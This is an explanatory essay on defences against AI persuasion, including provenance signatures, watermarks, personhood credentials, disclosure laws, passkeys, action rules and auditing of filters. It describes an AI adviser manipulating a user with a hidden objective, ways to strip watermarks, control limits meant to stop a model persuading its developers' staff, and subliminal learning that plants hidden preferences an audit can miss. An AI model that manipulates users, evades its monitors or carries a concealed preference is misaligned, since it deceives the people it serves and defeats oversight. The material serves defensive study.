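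The phone also has to check that the public key belongs to the union, not to an impostor who made his own pair. Usually an issuer checks the union's identity and signs a certificate linking its name to its key, and the phone comes with a list of trusted issuers. If the issuer checked the union's identity correctly, a pass proves that somebody with the union's secret key signed exactly this message.

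Both conditions can fail. A thief who copies the secret key can sign anything in the union's name, and so can an impostor who gets a certificate from a careless issuer. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created a false certificate for Google. Issuers can cancel certificates, but only after someone notices the problem. A persuader that can't forge a signature might instead talk a union official into signing its message.

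### Signed records of a file's history

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes a standard for digitally signing photographs, video and other files. A C2PA record can state which camera or program made the file, when, whether AI was involved and what edits followed. It includes a hash of the content, and the camera or program signs the whole record. If someone crops a photograph in software that supports the standard, the software can add an entry and sign again. Anyone who receives the file can check the signatures and recalculate the hash.

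Passing a signature check proves that a particular signer vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't prove that the picture shows a real event, because someone could point a camera that signs its photos at a screen. The result can also be misleading if a key was stolen or an issuer was careless.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and some websites discard attached data when a user uploads a file. The picture then looks like the many others that never had a record. News agencies that want to be believed will try to keep the record attached. Deceivers will remove any record that exposes them. A filter can therefore count a valid record in a file's favor, but it can't treat a missing record as a warning until nearly all files from honest sources have one.

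### Watermarks in AI output

A watermark is a signal inside the content, so it can survive copying that would remove an attached record. In one method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the words from the favoured groups, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text.

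Suppose the watermark raises the share to 65%. The table shows what a detector would find in replies of two lengths. One is 294 words, the average for the AI persuaders that beat champion debaters, and the other is much shorter. The table assumes that rewording half the text brings the share in that half back to 50%.

| Text with a watermark | Favoured words expected | Share of unmarked texts that would score as high |
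|---|---|---|
| 294 words, unchanged | 191 | Less than one in a million |
| 294 words, half reworded | 169 | About 0.6% |
| 20 words, unchanged | 13 | About 13% |

So a detector can give a nearly certain result for a long, unedited reply, a much less certain one after a rewrite, and little useful evidence for a short chat message. Even a clear result shows only that a system with this watermark probably wrote much of the text, not whether the text is true or whose interests it serves.

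A missing watermark does not prove that a human wrote a message. Adler and colleagues note that adversaries can alter AI output to avoid detection, that detectors make mistakes even on unaltered content, and that users of some open models can delete the watermarking code before running them. A hostile operator would probably choose such a model.

### Credentials for people

A certificate can also link a key to a named person. Estonian citizens, for example, can sign contracts online with their national identity cards. A credential like this could stop a stranger from posing as the nurse's manager, but the nurse would have to reveal her name wherever she used her own credential.

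Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential, which shows only that its holder is a real person. It relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. To enrol, someone might appear in person or present a physical document, and each issuer gives each person at most one credential. When the holder later joins a website, her phone proves that she has a valid credential without revealing which one, using a descendant of the interactive proofs described earlier. The website can tell if she tries to use the same credential twice. But neither the website nor the issuer can connect her account with what she does elsewhere, even if they work together.

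A credential proves that its issuer believed it was enrolling a real person who had not enrolled with it before. It doesn't prove who she is, so it can't directly stop one real person from impersonating another. It also doesn't prove that she writes her own messages. She could lend or sell her credential, and if a website lets one credential open unlimited accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI systems, much as people now solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each. A careless issuer could do more damage by enrolling people who don't exist.

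Limiting how each credential can be used makes large-scale deception harder. Suppose there are five issuers, each gives a person only one credential, and a website allows one account per credential. One person could open at most five accounts, so someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would need credentials from at least 2,000 people. If the credentials expired regularly, they would have to be obtained again. But these limits would not stop one AI system with one borrowed credential from talking to the nurse all day.

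These tools are at different stages of adoption. Signatures are routine on the web. Personhood credentials were still mainly a proposal in 2024, although Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant implementation. The European Union and California began requiring marks in AI-generated content by law in August 2026.

### The marking laws

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies whose AI systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026 and initially covered systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, an amending law that took effect on 30 September 2026, removed that threshold, according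 to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

The table compares the main duties. The European column follows the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The dates for California's platforms and cameras come from the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The chatbot rule comes from the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

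| Duty | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, machine-readable marks | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | SB 1000 removed the duty to offer users a visible label |
| Notice that a chatbot is an AI | Required unless it is obvious | Required of large companies' customer-service chatbots from 1 January 2027, if a reasonable person could mistake them for people |
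| Platforms that pass content on | Encouraged to keep the marks | Large platforms must let users inspect the marks from 1 January 2027 |
| Cameras and recorders | No duty under Article 50 | Provenance features in new devices from 2028 |

California's hidden marks must identify the company, the AI system and the time of creation, and must be extraordinarily difficult to remove. Companies must also offer a free tool for checking them. But the law requires the marks only as far as technically feasible, and it doesn't require companies to monitor what their licensees do. If a company knows that a licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee.

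These laws require certain companies to add marks, but a file can lose its mark before someone sees it, and operators who break the law may never add one.

The laws would do little for the nurse, who already knows that she is talking to an AI. California's marks don't cover text, and a European mark would confirm only that a machine wrote the advice. None of the duties in the table would require her employer to reveal that it had set the chatbot to fill shifts.

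### Does knowing the origin weaken persuasion?

An accurate label might still help if people are more cautious once they know that an AI wrote a message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024 (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Each person read a message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all four messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

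Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Their support moved by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference overall.

| Comparison | Difference in final support, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |
| AI label against human label, only readers who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to +0.10 |
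| AI label against human label, older readers | −3.13 | −5.80 to −0.46 |

The comparison with no label matters most for policy, because human writing would normally carry no label. The lower end of its interval is 1.73 points, so the study can't rule out that an AI label removes up to about 18% of the effect (1.73 / 9.74), but it does make a large reduction unlikely for messages of this kind. Disbelief in the label can't explain the result, since 94.6% of readers who saw the AI label believed it. Among readers who saw no label, 31% correctly thought an AI had written the message and 39% thought a person had.

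Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views on, and their messages relied on evidence and expert support. They suggest that readers may find such arguments credible whoever writes them, and that a label might matter more for an AI message that imitates personal experience. Each reader saw only one message, so the experiment can't show how labels would affect someone who talks with a trusted chatbot for months.

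Earlier studies disagree about the effect of AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. A third found that disclosure had minimal effect on the persuasiveness of messages tailored to the reader's personality.

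Part of the disagreement may arise because some researchers asked people how persuasive an argument was, while others measured whether it changed their minds. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that these two measures don't necessarily agree. A reader may rate an AI's argument lower and still adopt its conclusion. For a protective filter, the change in the reader's views or decisions is the better measure.

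More specific information seems to help more. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, warnings that revealed the adviser's tactics and hidden incentives removed more than three-quarters of its influence. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, since one used a single message and the other a conversation with a hostile adviser. But it makes sense that the nurse would learn more from "this adviser is trying to fill shifts" than from "this adviser is an AI", which would be equally true of a chatbot that recommends rest. Knowing the adviser's goal gives her a reason to doubt this particular advice.

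### Blocking instead of labelling

A filter could block messages that fail an origin check, and a message that never reaches the nurse can't persuade her. So the weak effect of labels isn't evidence against blocking. If her email program rejects a message forged to look like it came from her bank, it doesn't matter how she would have reacted to a warning.

Blocking messages that fail a check makes sense when a valid sender should always be able to pass it. If the bank signs all its messages, the filter can safely reject any unsigned message that claims to be from the bank. Blocking is much riskier for messages from strangers. Suppose 1,000 strangers contact the nurse, and 100 of them are fakes with no personhood credential. If 80% of the 900 honest strangers also lack one, a filter that blocks everyone without a credential stops all 100 fakes but also blocks 720 honest people. If only 5%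 of the honest strangers lack one, it wrongly blocks 45.

The burden would fall mainly on people who can't or don't want to enrol. Adler and colleagues list threats to equal access and free expression among the main risks of their proposal, along with the power it could give to issuers and websites. They also suggest milder options, such as labelling verified accounts, showing them more prominently or letting users choose whether to hide unverified ones.

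Blocking all AI-generated messages would be a poor policy for most users, because it would remove honest medical information and translations as well as manipulation. The nurse would also lose a chatbot that she chose to use and that may often give her good advice.

### What origin checks can't reach

The nurse's chatbot would pass an accurate origin check, because her employer can give it a hidden objective without concealing who runs it or that it is an AI. A signed statement of the chatbot's objective might help, but the signature would prove only who made the statement, so the nurse would still have to decide whether to believe it.

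An AI's argument can also reach her through a person. Her manager might ask an AI for the best way to persuade tired staff to take extra shifts, then repeat its answer in his own signed message. The signature would be valid, and he would pass a personhood check. Similarly, under European law, AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Review may remove errors but still leave the AI's choice of arguments intact.

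Authentic material can mislead too. An intact C2PA record could show that a photograph of a crowded ward, presented as today's, is old. But if the manager sends a genuine photograph of cheerful colleagues on last night's shift, the record will confirm every detail and won't show that he left out ten others of exhausted staff. Adler and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale, in which AI-controlled accounts spread posts that real people wrote, making them look more popular than they are.

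Defenders of origin checks can reply that the checks still stop impersonation and fake crowds, which may matter a great deal outside the laboratory. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that people often misjudge how common an opinion is and tend to conform to those around them, so large numbers of cheap automated accounts could change minds by making an idea look popular. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, suggest that the main risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI content, even if single messages are only modestly persuasive. They cite a China-based operation that used AI tools to write polarising posts on both sides of the political spectrum.

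Neither work measures how many people changed their minds because of a fake crowd. There is better evidence that such crowds exist. Adler and colleagues cite a 2017 US public consultation on internet regulation that received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments. A limit of a few comments per person would have made it much harder to submit so many, but the number of comments doesn't show how much they influenced anyone.

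Experiments suggest that AI often doesn't need a false identity or a crowd of supporters to persuade people. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, readers saw no such crowd, and they changed their views about as much when they knew that an AI had written the message. The AI systems that beat champion debaters also persuaded people in one-to-one conversations, although those people didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a human. If these results carry over to ordinary life, even perfect checks on a message's origin would leave much of AI's persuasive power intact.

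But Felix Simon objected that persuaders outside experiments struggle to get attention at all, and a familiar name or voice is one way to get it. Senator Becker's office says that scams, including those using cloned voices and fabricated images, cost Americans more than $1 billion a year, though it gives no breakdown and was promoting the senator's own law. If a scammer poses as the hospital's payroll office and asks the nurse for her bank details, the request works mainly because she thinks she knows the sender. A signature check could stop the message, however well an AI had written it, if the real payroll office signs its messages and her phone rejects any that claim to come from the office but lack its signature.

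## Can simple fixed rules block persuasion?

A program that rejects unsigned payroll messages doesn't have to judge whether they are convincing. Other fixed rules have the same advantage. Some check messages for particular claims, and others limit what the user can do after reading a message, regardless of what it says.

### Lists of false claims

The simplest rule about content is to have a program flag any message that matches a list of claims fact-checkers have already rejected. How much harm this could prevent depends on what share of the harm comes from false claims. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that share for Facebook links about Covid-19 vaccines in a 2024 study in *Science*.

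Researchers showed thousands of people the headlines of 130 stories and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). They used these results, other people's ratings of the headlines and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely in the first three months of 2021. They then combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had viewed the link. The table also draws on CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota.

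| | Links flagged as misinformation | Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links | Hundreds of millions |
| Harm per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated fall in vaccination intentions per American Facebook user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

The unflagged links did about 46 times as much harm in total because so many more people saw them. If Facebook had deleted every flagged link, it would have prevented only 0.05 of the combined 2.33 points, or about 2%.

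The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline said a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan notes that most people on social media probably never read past the headline. A list of false claims can't catch this headline, because the doctor did die two weeks after his vaccination.

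These figures are estimates of people's intentions, extrapolated from a survey, and they exclude photos and videos that users posted directly. Facebook also showed flagged posts to fewer people, so fact-checking may partly explain their low view count. The 2% is therefore an estimate of the further gain Facebook could have made by deleting what its fact-checkers had already found, not of what the fact-checkers had achieved.

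A rule that checks only accuracy misses most of the harm. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health, whether or not it was accurate. A rule against all such headlines would catch more, but it would also block honest warnings, such as the news in April 2021 that American regulators had paused one vaccine because of rare blood clots.

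Allen suggests that platforms should prioritise reviewing the people and organisations with the most followers. That makes sense when one headline reaches 50 million people, but it is much less useful against a chatbot that can write a different message for each person in a private conversation. The nurse's chatbot also doesn't have to make false claims, because her overdue bills are real.

### Checking the request and ignoring the reason

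Computer security engineers faced a related problem in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although some of them might be hostile and could run any program they liked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a component called a reference monitor, which would check every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what its user was allowed to do. If the list let a user read a file but not change it, the monitor would block any change the user's program attempted, so nobody would need to recognise which programs were hostile.

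Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that every attempt go through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the time failed on all three. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system was working on the program's behalf. The operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into it several times, which Anderson took as sufficient evidence that it couldn't protect itself from tampering. He noted that if they had failed, this wouldn't have shown that the system was secure, because they might have missed something.

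An action rule, such as an overnight wait before the nurse can accept a shift, can protect a user in the same way. But a rule that runs only on her phone doesn't check every attempt, because she can still accept a shift by calling the ward. To cover every route, the rule would have to run in the hospital's booking system, where her employer could change it.

Anderson's design also relied on an outside authority to decide what each user could do, and on other measures to establish who each user was. If somebody talked an authorised user into doing something foolish that he was permitted to do, the design would not stop him.

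### Login keys

Passkeys come close to meeting Anderson's requirements for one action, logging in to a website. A passkey is a secret key stored on the user's phone, computer or a small separate device. When the nurse registers with the hospital's website, her phone creates a pair of keys, sends the public key to the website and stores the secret key under the website's name. At each login, the website sends a random number, and her phone signs it with the secret key and returns the signature.

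Her phone selects the key by the website's verified name. If she follows a link to a perfect copy of the login page at a different address, the phone finds no key under that name and signs nothing. Even if she is convinced the page is genuine and taps the button repeatedly, the impostor won't get a signature that works on the real site.

NIST, the American standards agency, defines phishing resistance as the ability to keep login secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Codes that users type in don't qualify, because a user could type one into a fake page and the impostor could then enter it on the real page before it expired.

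An attack on the internet company Cloudflare in July 2022 tested this protection. According to Cloudflare (2022), at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, linking to a copy of the company's login page. The attacker had registered the address less than 40 minutes earlier, so the company's system for spotting imitations of its name had not yet found it. Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried the passwords on the real site but could not log in, because every login also required a physical security key.

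The messages persuaded three people, and the content checks came too late for them, but the attacker still couldn't log in. The case is good evidence because Cloudflare confirmed that its employees fell for the message. But Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits, and a security key protects only the login. The fake page was also designed to install software that would have given the attacker control of the victim's computer. No employee reached that step, and Cloudflare says a different defence would have blocked the installation.

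The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the passkey standard, estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. In its survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75% had set up at least one and 49% used them regularly where they could. But 57% of the 1,400 organisations it surveyed still relied mainly on staff logins that an impostor could capture. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now recommends passkeys wherever a service supports them (*Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*, 2026).

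This kind of protection needn't slow people down. In an earlier article, the NCSC cited Microsoft's finding that logging in with a passkey took 8 seconds on average, compared with 69 seconds for a password and a second check.

The agency had held back in 2025 partly because of problems with account recovery, according to Mobile ID World's *UK Cyber Agency Tells Consumers to Ditch Passwords for Phone-Based Passkey Authentication*. Websites need a way to restore access for customers who lose their phones. If a helpdesk worker can do this after a sympathetic conversation, a persuader can target the worker instead of the passkey, so in Anderson's terms not every attempt goes through the check.

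### The payee-name check

British banks have used a weaker rule for transfers, called Confirmation of Payee, since 2020. When a customer enters a new recipient's name and account number, her bank asks the recipient's bank whether they match. She then sees that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that the bank couldn't check it. This can expose a scammer who claims to be the hospital's payroll office but gives his own account number.

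Unlike a passkey, this check usually lets the customer continue after a mismatch. The scammer can tell her beforehand that the account is in a parent company's name. A persuader skilled enough to get her to send the money can probably also get her to ignore a warning about the name. If a man has spent months convincing her that he loves her, she may want to pay him under his own name, which will match the account.

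Banks have a good reason not to block every payment with a mismatched name. Honest people use nicknames, married names and trading names, whereas a website's name either matches a stored key or doesn't. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 new payments are scams with the wrong name, and that 2% of the legitimate payments also have a mismatch. Blocking every mismatch would stop the 10 scams and about 200 legitimate payments.

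### Waiting periods and second approvals

A delay works even when the name matches. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But this depends on someone becoming suspicious, which a persuader can try to prevent. A fixed rule would hold every first payment to a new recipient for the same length of time.

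Persuasion fades too slowly for an overnight delay to weaken it much. David Rand reported that among British voters, about half of the effect of talking to an AI remained after a month. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, about 98% remains after one day (0.5 to the power of 1/30) and 85% after a week. Panic over a false deadline may pass much faster than a political opinion, so the calculation probably understates how much a delay helps against that kind of pressure. Against a calm, well-argued case, the benefit must come mainly from what the user does in the meantime. For example, the nurse could look up the normal rate or talk to a colleague.

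Waiting does the most harm when an honest request is urgent. An overnight wait would stop her from taking a well-paid shift that starts this evening.

Another option is to require a second person's approval. Suppose a persuader has a 30% chance of convincing any one person. If two people must agree and they judge independently, its chance falls to 9%. But if the first person, once convinced, persuades the second 80% of the time, the chance is 24%, not much lower than with one person. Requiring two approvals also blocks more honest requests. If each person independently approves 90% of them, the two together approve only 81%.

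The second person should therefore see the facts without hearing the first person's argument. For instance, the nurse's sister could receive the pay rate and the hours the nurse has already worked that week, but not the chatbot's messages.

### Does a simple rule have too few responses?

The law of requisite variety suggests that rules this simple shouldn't work. Under this law, a regulator with few responses can't hold an outcome steady against many different disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

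Suppose a regulator has *r* possible responses to *d* disturbances, and no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Any one outcome can then occur at most once for each response, so at most *r* disturbances can lead to it. The *d* disturbances must therefore lead to at least *d* / *r* different outcomes.

For the nurse, the disturbances are the chatbot's arguments and the responses are the filter's warnings. Suppose the chatbot has 12 arguments, the filter has three stock warnings, and the same warning affects her differently for each argument. There will then be at least four different outcomes, or at least 400 if the chatbot has 1,200 arguments. A filter that answers persuasion with persuasion therefore needs a range of warnings to match the persuader's range of arguments, which is close to Christiano's view that a defender must be about as sophisticated as the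 attacker.

The law doesn't apply to a filter that can refuse, because it assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. If the filter deletes everything the chatbot writes, the nurse reads nothing, whichever argument the chatbot used. If a response can produce the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, one outcome can cover up to *r* × *k* of them, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to *d* / (*rk*). For a blanket refusal, *k* equals *d*, so one response produces a single outcome for all 1,200 arguments, and it also blocks any that nobody has thought of yet.

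The filter has also deleted every good message. If the chatbot had written that she looked overworked and should turn the shifts down, she wouldn't have seen that either. To let good messages through, the filter must tell them apart from bad ones, which means judging content again. A filter that requires a proof with each message avoids that judgement but blocks most useful advice.

An action rule is narrower because it blocks only what the person can do. Under the overnight wait, the nurse can read every message, but she can't book a shift tonight whatever the chatbot says. The messages can still change her opinion of the shifts, so the chatbot's choice of argument may matter again tomorrow.

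### Limits on what the persuader can send

A rule can restrict the form of messages rather than block them all or let them all through. One set of proposals applies this approach to AI developers, whose staff are the first people to talk to a new model and might be the first it persuades. The proposals rely on limits rather than detectors because they assume that neither people nor programs can easily detect the persuasion. They also assume that persuasion takes time, so no ten words could win someone over.

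Under these proposals, a developer could restrict the model's output to mathematical proofs, code and scientific text. Staff would begin with text alone, and the developer would later add images, then audio, then video. Staff would exchange less than one message every four minutes and take an hour's break after each hour. A weaker model could reword the new model's output, in case the exact phrasing matters, and reword the staff's messages so that they reveal less about who wrote them.

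The rest of the scheme assumes that some persuasion will succeed anyway. The people who talk to the model would have no power to change the company's code or its access permissions, so a convinced employee could do little for the model directly. Each would work with a partner from a different background, and one of them would approve each of the model's replies before the other saw it. This is a form of second approval meant to keep the two people's judgements independent.

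Nobody has tested the whole scheme against a superhuman persuader. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as they were. If the only limit were 15 messages an hour, the nurse would still read about 4,400 words an hour at 294 words a message, the AI's average in that study.

A much tighter limit would let the adviser choose only from a fixed menu of answers. Suppose the nurse asks about the extra shifts and the chatbot can reply only with a number from 1 to 8. Each number stands for an answer her union wrote in advance, such as "take none", "take one", "take all four" or "ask for the normal rate first". Choosing among eight possibilities conveys three bits of information, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A 294-word reply can carry nearly 1,800 bits, at roughly six bits a word.

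With only three bits to pick an answer from the menu, the chatbot can't mention her bills, flatter her or invent a deadline, because it doesn't write any of the text she reads. But it can still recommend "take all four", even if that is the worst answer on the menu. If she follows its advice because it has been right for months, the harm is just as great as if it had written her a persuasive essay.

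The narrow menu makes bad advice less convincing, but no less harmful if she takes it. To limit the harm, the union would have to remove any answer that could do serious damage. The protection would then come from the menu's author, who would need to know in advance which answers are dangerous.

### Beliefs, small steps and the off switch

Many effects of persuasion involve no action that a rule could block. In the experiments with champion debaters, people changed their opinions of government policies without doing anything except moving a slider. A voter eventually acts, but no program can block her secret ballot, and a waiting period would be useless when the persuader has had months to prepare. A rule could make the politician in the earlier example wait before dismissing his longtime adviser, but it couldn't stop him from ignoring the adviser.

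Another difficulty is that the harm in the vaccine study came from what people didn't do. A rule that makes people wait before they act can't help someone a headline has persuaded not to get vaccinated, and it would make things worse if it applied to vaccination appointments.

Even where there is an action to block, a persuader can keep each step within the rules. If a bank limits transfers to £1,000 a day, a scammer can ask for £900 a day and have £9,000 after ten days. A monthly limit of £2,000 would cap the loss, but it would also stop the customer from paying a builder. Slowing transfers still helps somewhat, because it gives the customer or her family time to notice. A similar limit would help the nurse less, because she might take one extra shift a week for a year without any single week looking unusual.

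A persuader can also ask the user to turn the rule off. Passkeys resist this because the phone gives the user no way to override the rule. Users can override the payee-name check, and they could override most rules they set for themselves. If the nurse can cancel her overnight wait in the phone's settings, the chatbot has to persuade her to do that too, but cancelling takes only a few seconds.

A rule can protect against this if changing it is also slow. If cancelling the overnight wait takes a week, the chatbot can't persuade the nurse to skip it tonight. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme similarly lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't reverse the decision early. People who join have decided not to trust their own future judgement about gambling. The nurse would have to decide the same about extra shifts, and she would then have to wait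 overnight even when the rent was due and the hospital offered her a fair rate for that night.

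## Does being small and auditable free a filter from alignment doubts?

The nurse can read the whole rule behind her overnight wait before she agrees to it. The rule has no aims of its own, so she doesn't have to worry that it is secretly trying to get her to work more. She can't read a language model this way, however small it is, so how much an audit can settle depends on what kind of program the filter is.

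### What an audit can establish

| Filter | What an auditor can do | What this establishes | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules, such as the pay-rate rule | Read every line and prove some properties | What the program will do with any message | Whether these are the right rules |
| Trained classifier that flags or passes each message | Count its errors on test messages | Its error rates on similar messages | What it does with unusual or carefully chosen messages |
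| Small language model that writes warnings | Try prompts and read the answers | How it behaved on those prompts | What it would write in other circumstances |

An auditor could prove that the pay-rate rule never deletes a message, sends nothing off the nurse's phone and treats every employer's offers alike, but it could still be a bad rule. If its author entered only daytime rates, the chatbot could quote the daytime rate for a night shift and pass the check. Proofs also get harder as more rules are added, because 30 rules that each may or may not apply to a message allow about a billion combinations.

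A classifier learns from examples, and nobody can tell what it will do by inspecting it. Suppose it catches 900 of 1,000 manipulative test messages. Its detection rate on messages of that kind is about 90%, give or take two points. But suppose it also lets through any message that mentions a certain staffing agency, because of a flaw in its examples or because somebody planted the exception. If one message in 10,000 mentions the agency, there is about a 90% chance that the test includes no such message and therefore misses the exception.

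With a small language model, the auditor can test an even smaller share of the possible cases. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 fragments. A classifier with a fixed warning can mislead the nurse only by showing or withholding that warning, but a language-model warden writes its own text, so it can also give her bad reasons. The ability to explain also makes a warden useful, since in simulations, wardens that explained the problem protected people much better than a fixed notice did.

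### Traits a small model can inherit

Developers often train models on other models' output, which can pass on more than skill. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported one such effect, called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment in four steps.

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
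2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. It starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student about animals. It often names owls, and it also mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

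Cloud and colleagues concluded that a teacher model can pass a preference to a student through numbers only if the two share a base model. Their theory is that when a student imitates a teacher that started from the same parameters, the student's parameters move toward the teacher's, whatever the training data is about. If the shared-base condition had no exceptions, the nurse's union could avoid the problem by choosing a base model unrelated to the one that generated its training data.

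Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it isn't strict. They trained many small research models as students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from models without one. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and by how much their preference typically exceeded a matched control's.

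| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the 14% is well above chance, so using an unrelated base model greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

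Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues dispute this. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that the effect was strongest with the smallest ones. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained in full. Full training needed far more data to produce the same effect, but Tang and colleagues observed it there too. These findings are a concern for a union on a small budget, which would probably choose a cheap add-on.

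An auditor could easily miss an inherited preference. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a student model with 7 billion parameters on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a background instruction that the student was ChatGPT. They then asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instruction, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% when told that it was Qwen, its real name. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%, so an auditor who used the Qwen instruction could have read 5,000 answers and concluded that the student avoided wolves. Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can also mislead. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

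Many small models learn from a larger model's next-word probabilities instead of its text. Tang and colleagues found that this passed on preferences more consistently than number lists did, and with less training. One example they cite is Google's Gemma family, which includes Gemma 3 4B, one of the small wardens that did best in simulations.

These experiments don't show that any small model on the market has inherited a hostile aim. The students acquired a preference for animals, and none of the experiments tested a filter. A milder inherited bias is easier to imagine. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a teacher that favoured a target such as the United Kingdom answered ordinary questions. Rules and an AI judge told what the target was removed answers that referred to it, but students still acquired the preference. A filter that had acquired a preference for one staffing agency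 might screen that agency's offers less strictly.

Written rules can't inherit anything this way. Even if a large AI drafts them, a person can read the draft before using it.

### Mistakes that models share

Models can also make the same mistakes without any hidden preference, which matters to anyone who hopes a second filter will catch what the first one misses. Suppose two filters each judge 90% of messages correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same message only 1% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a standard measure of how far models depart from independence:

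error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models count as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. Two filters that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of messages if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and both are wrong about 5.5% of messages. The second filter then catches about 45% of the first one's mistakes, instead of the 90% expected under independence.

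Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for models' confidence and which wrong answer they chose. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, so a second filter from a different company may add less protection than it appears to. The lower overlap among weaker models is mildly encouraging for a user who combines several weak filters. But the comparison doesn't measure how far a weak filter shares the mistakes of a much stronger persuader.

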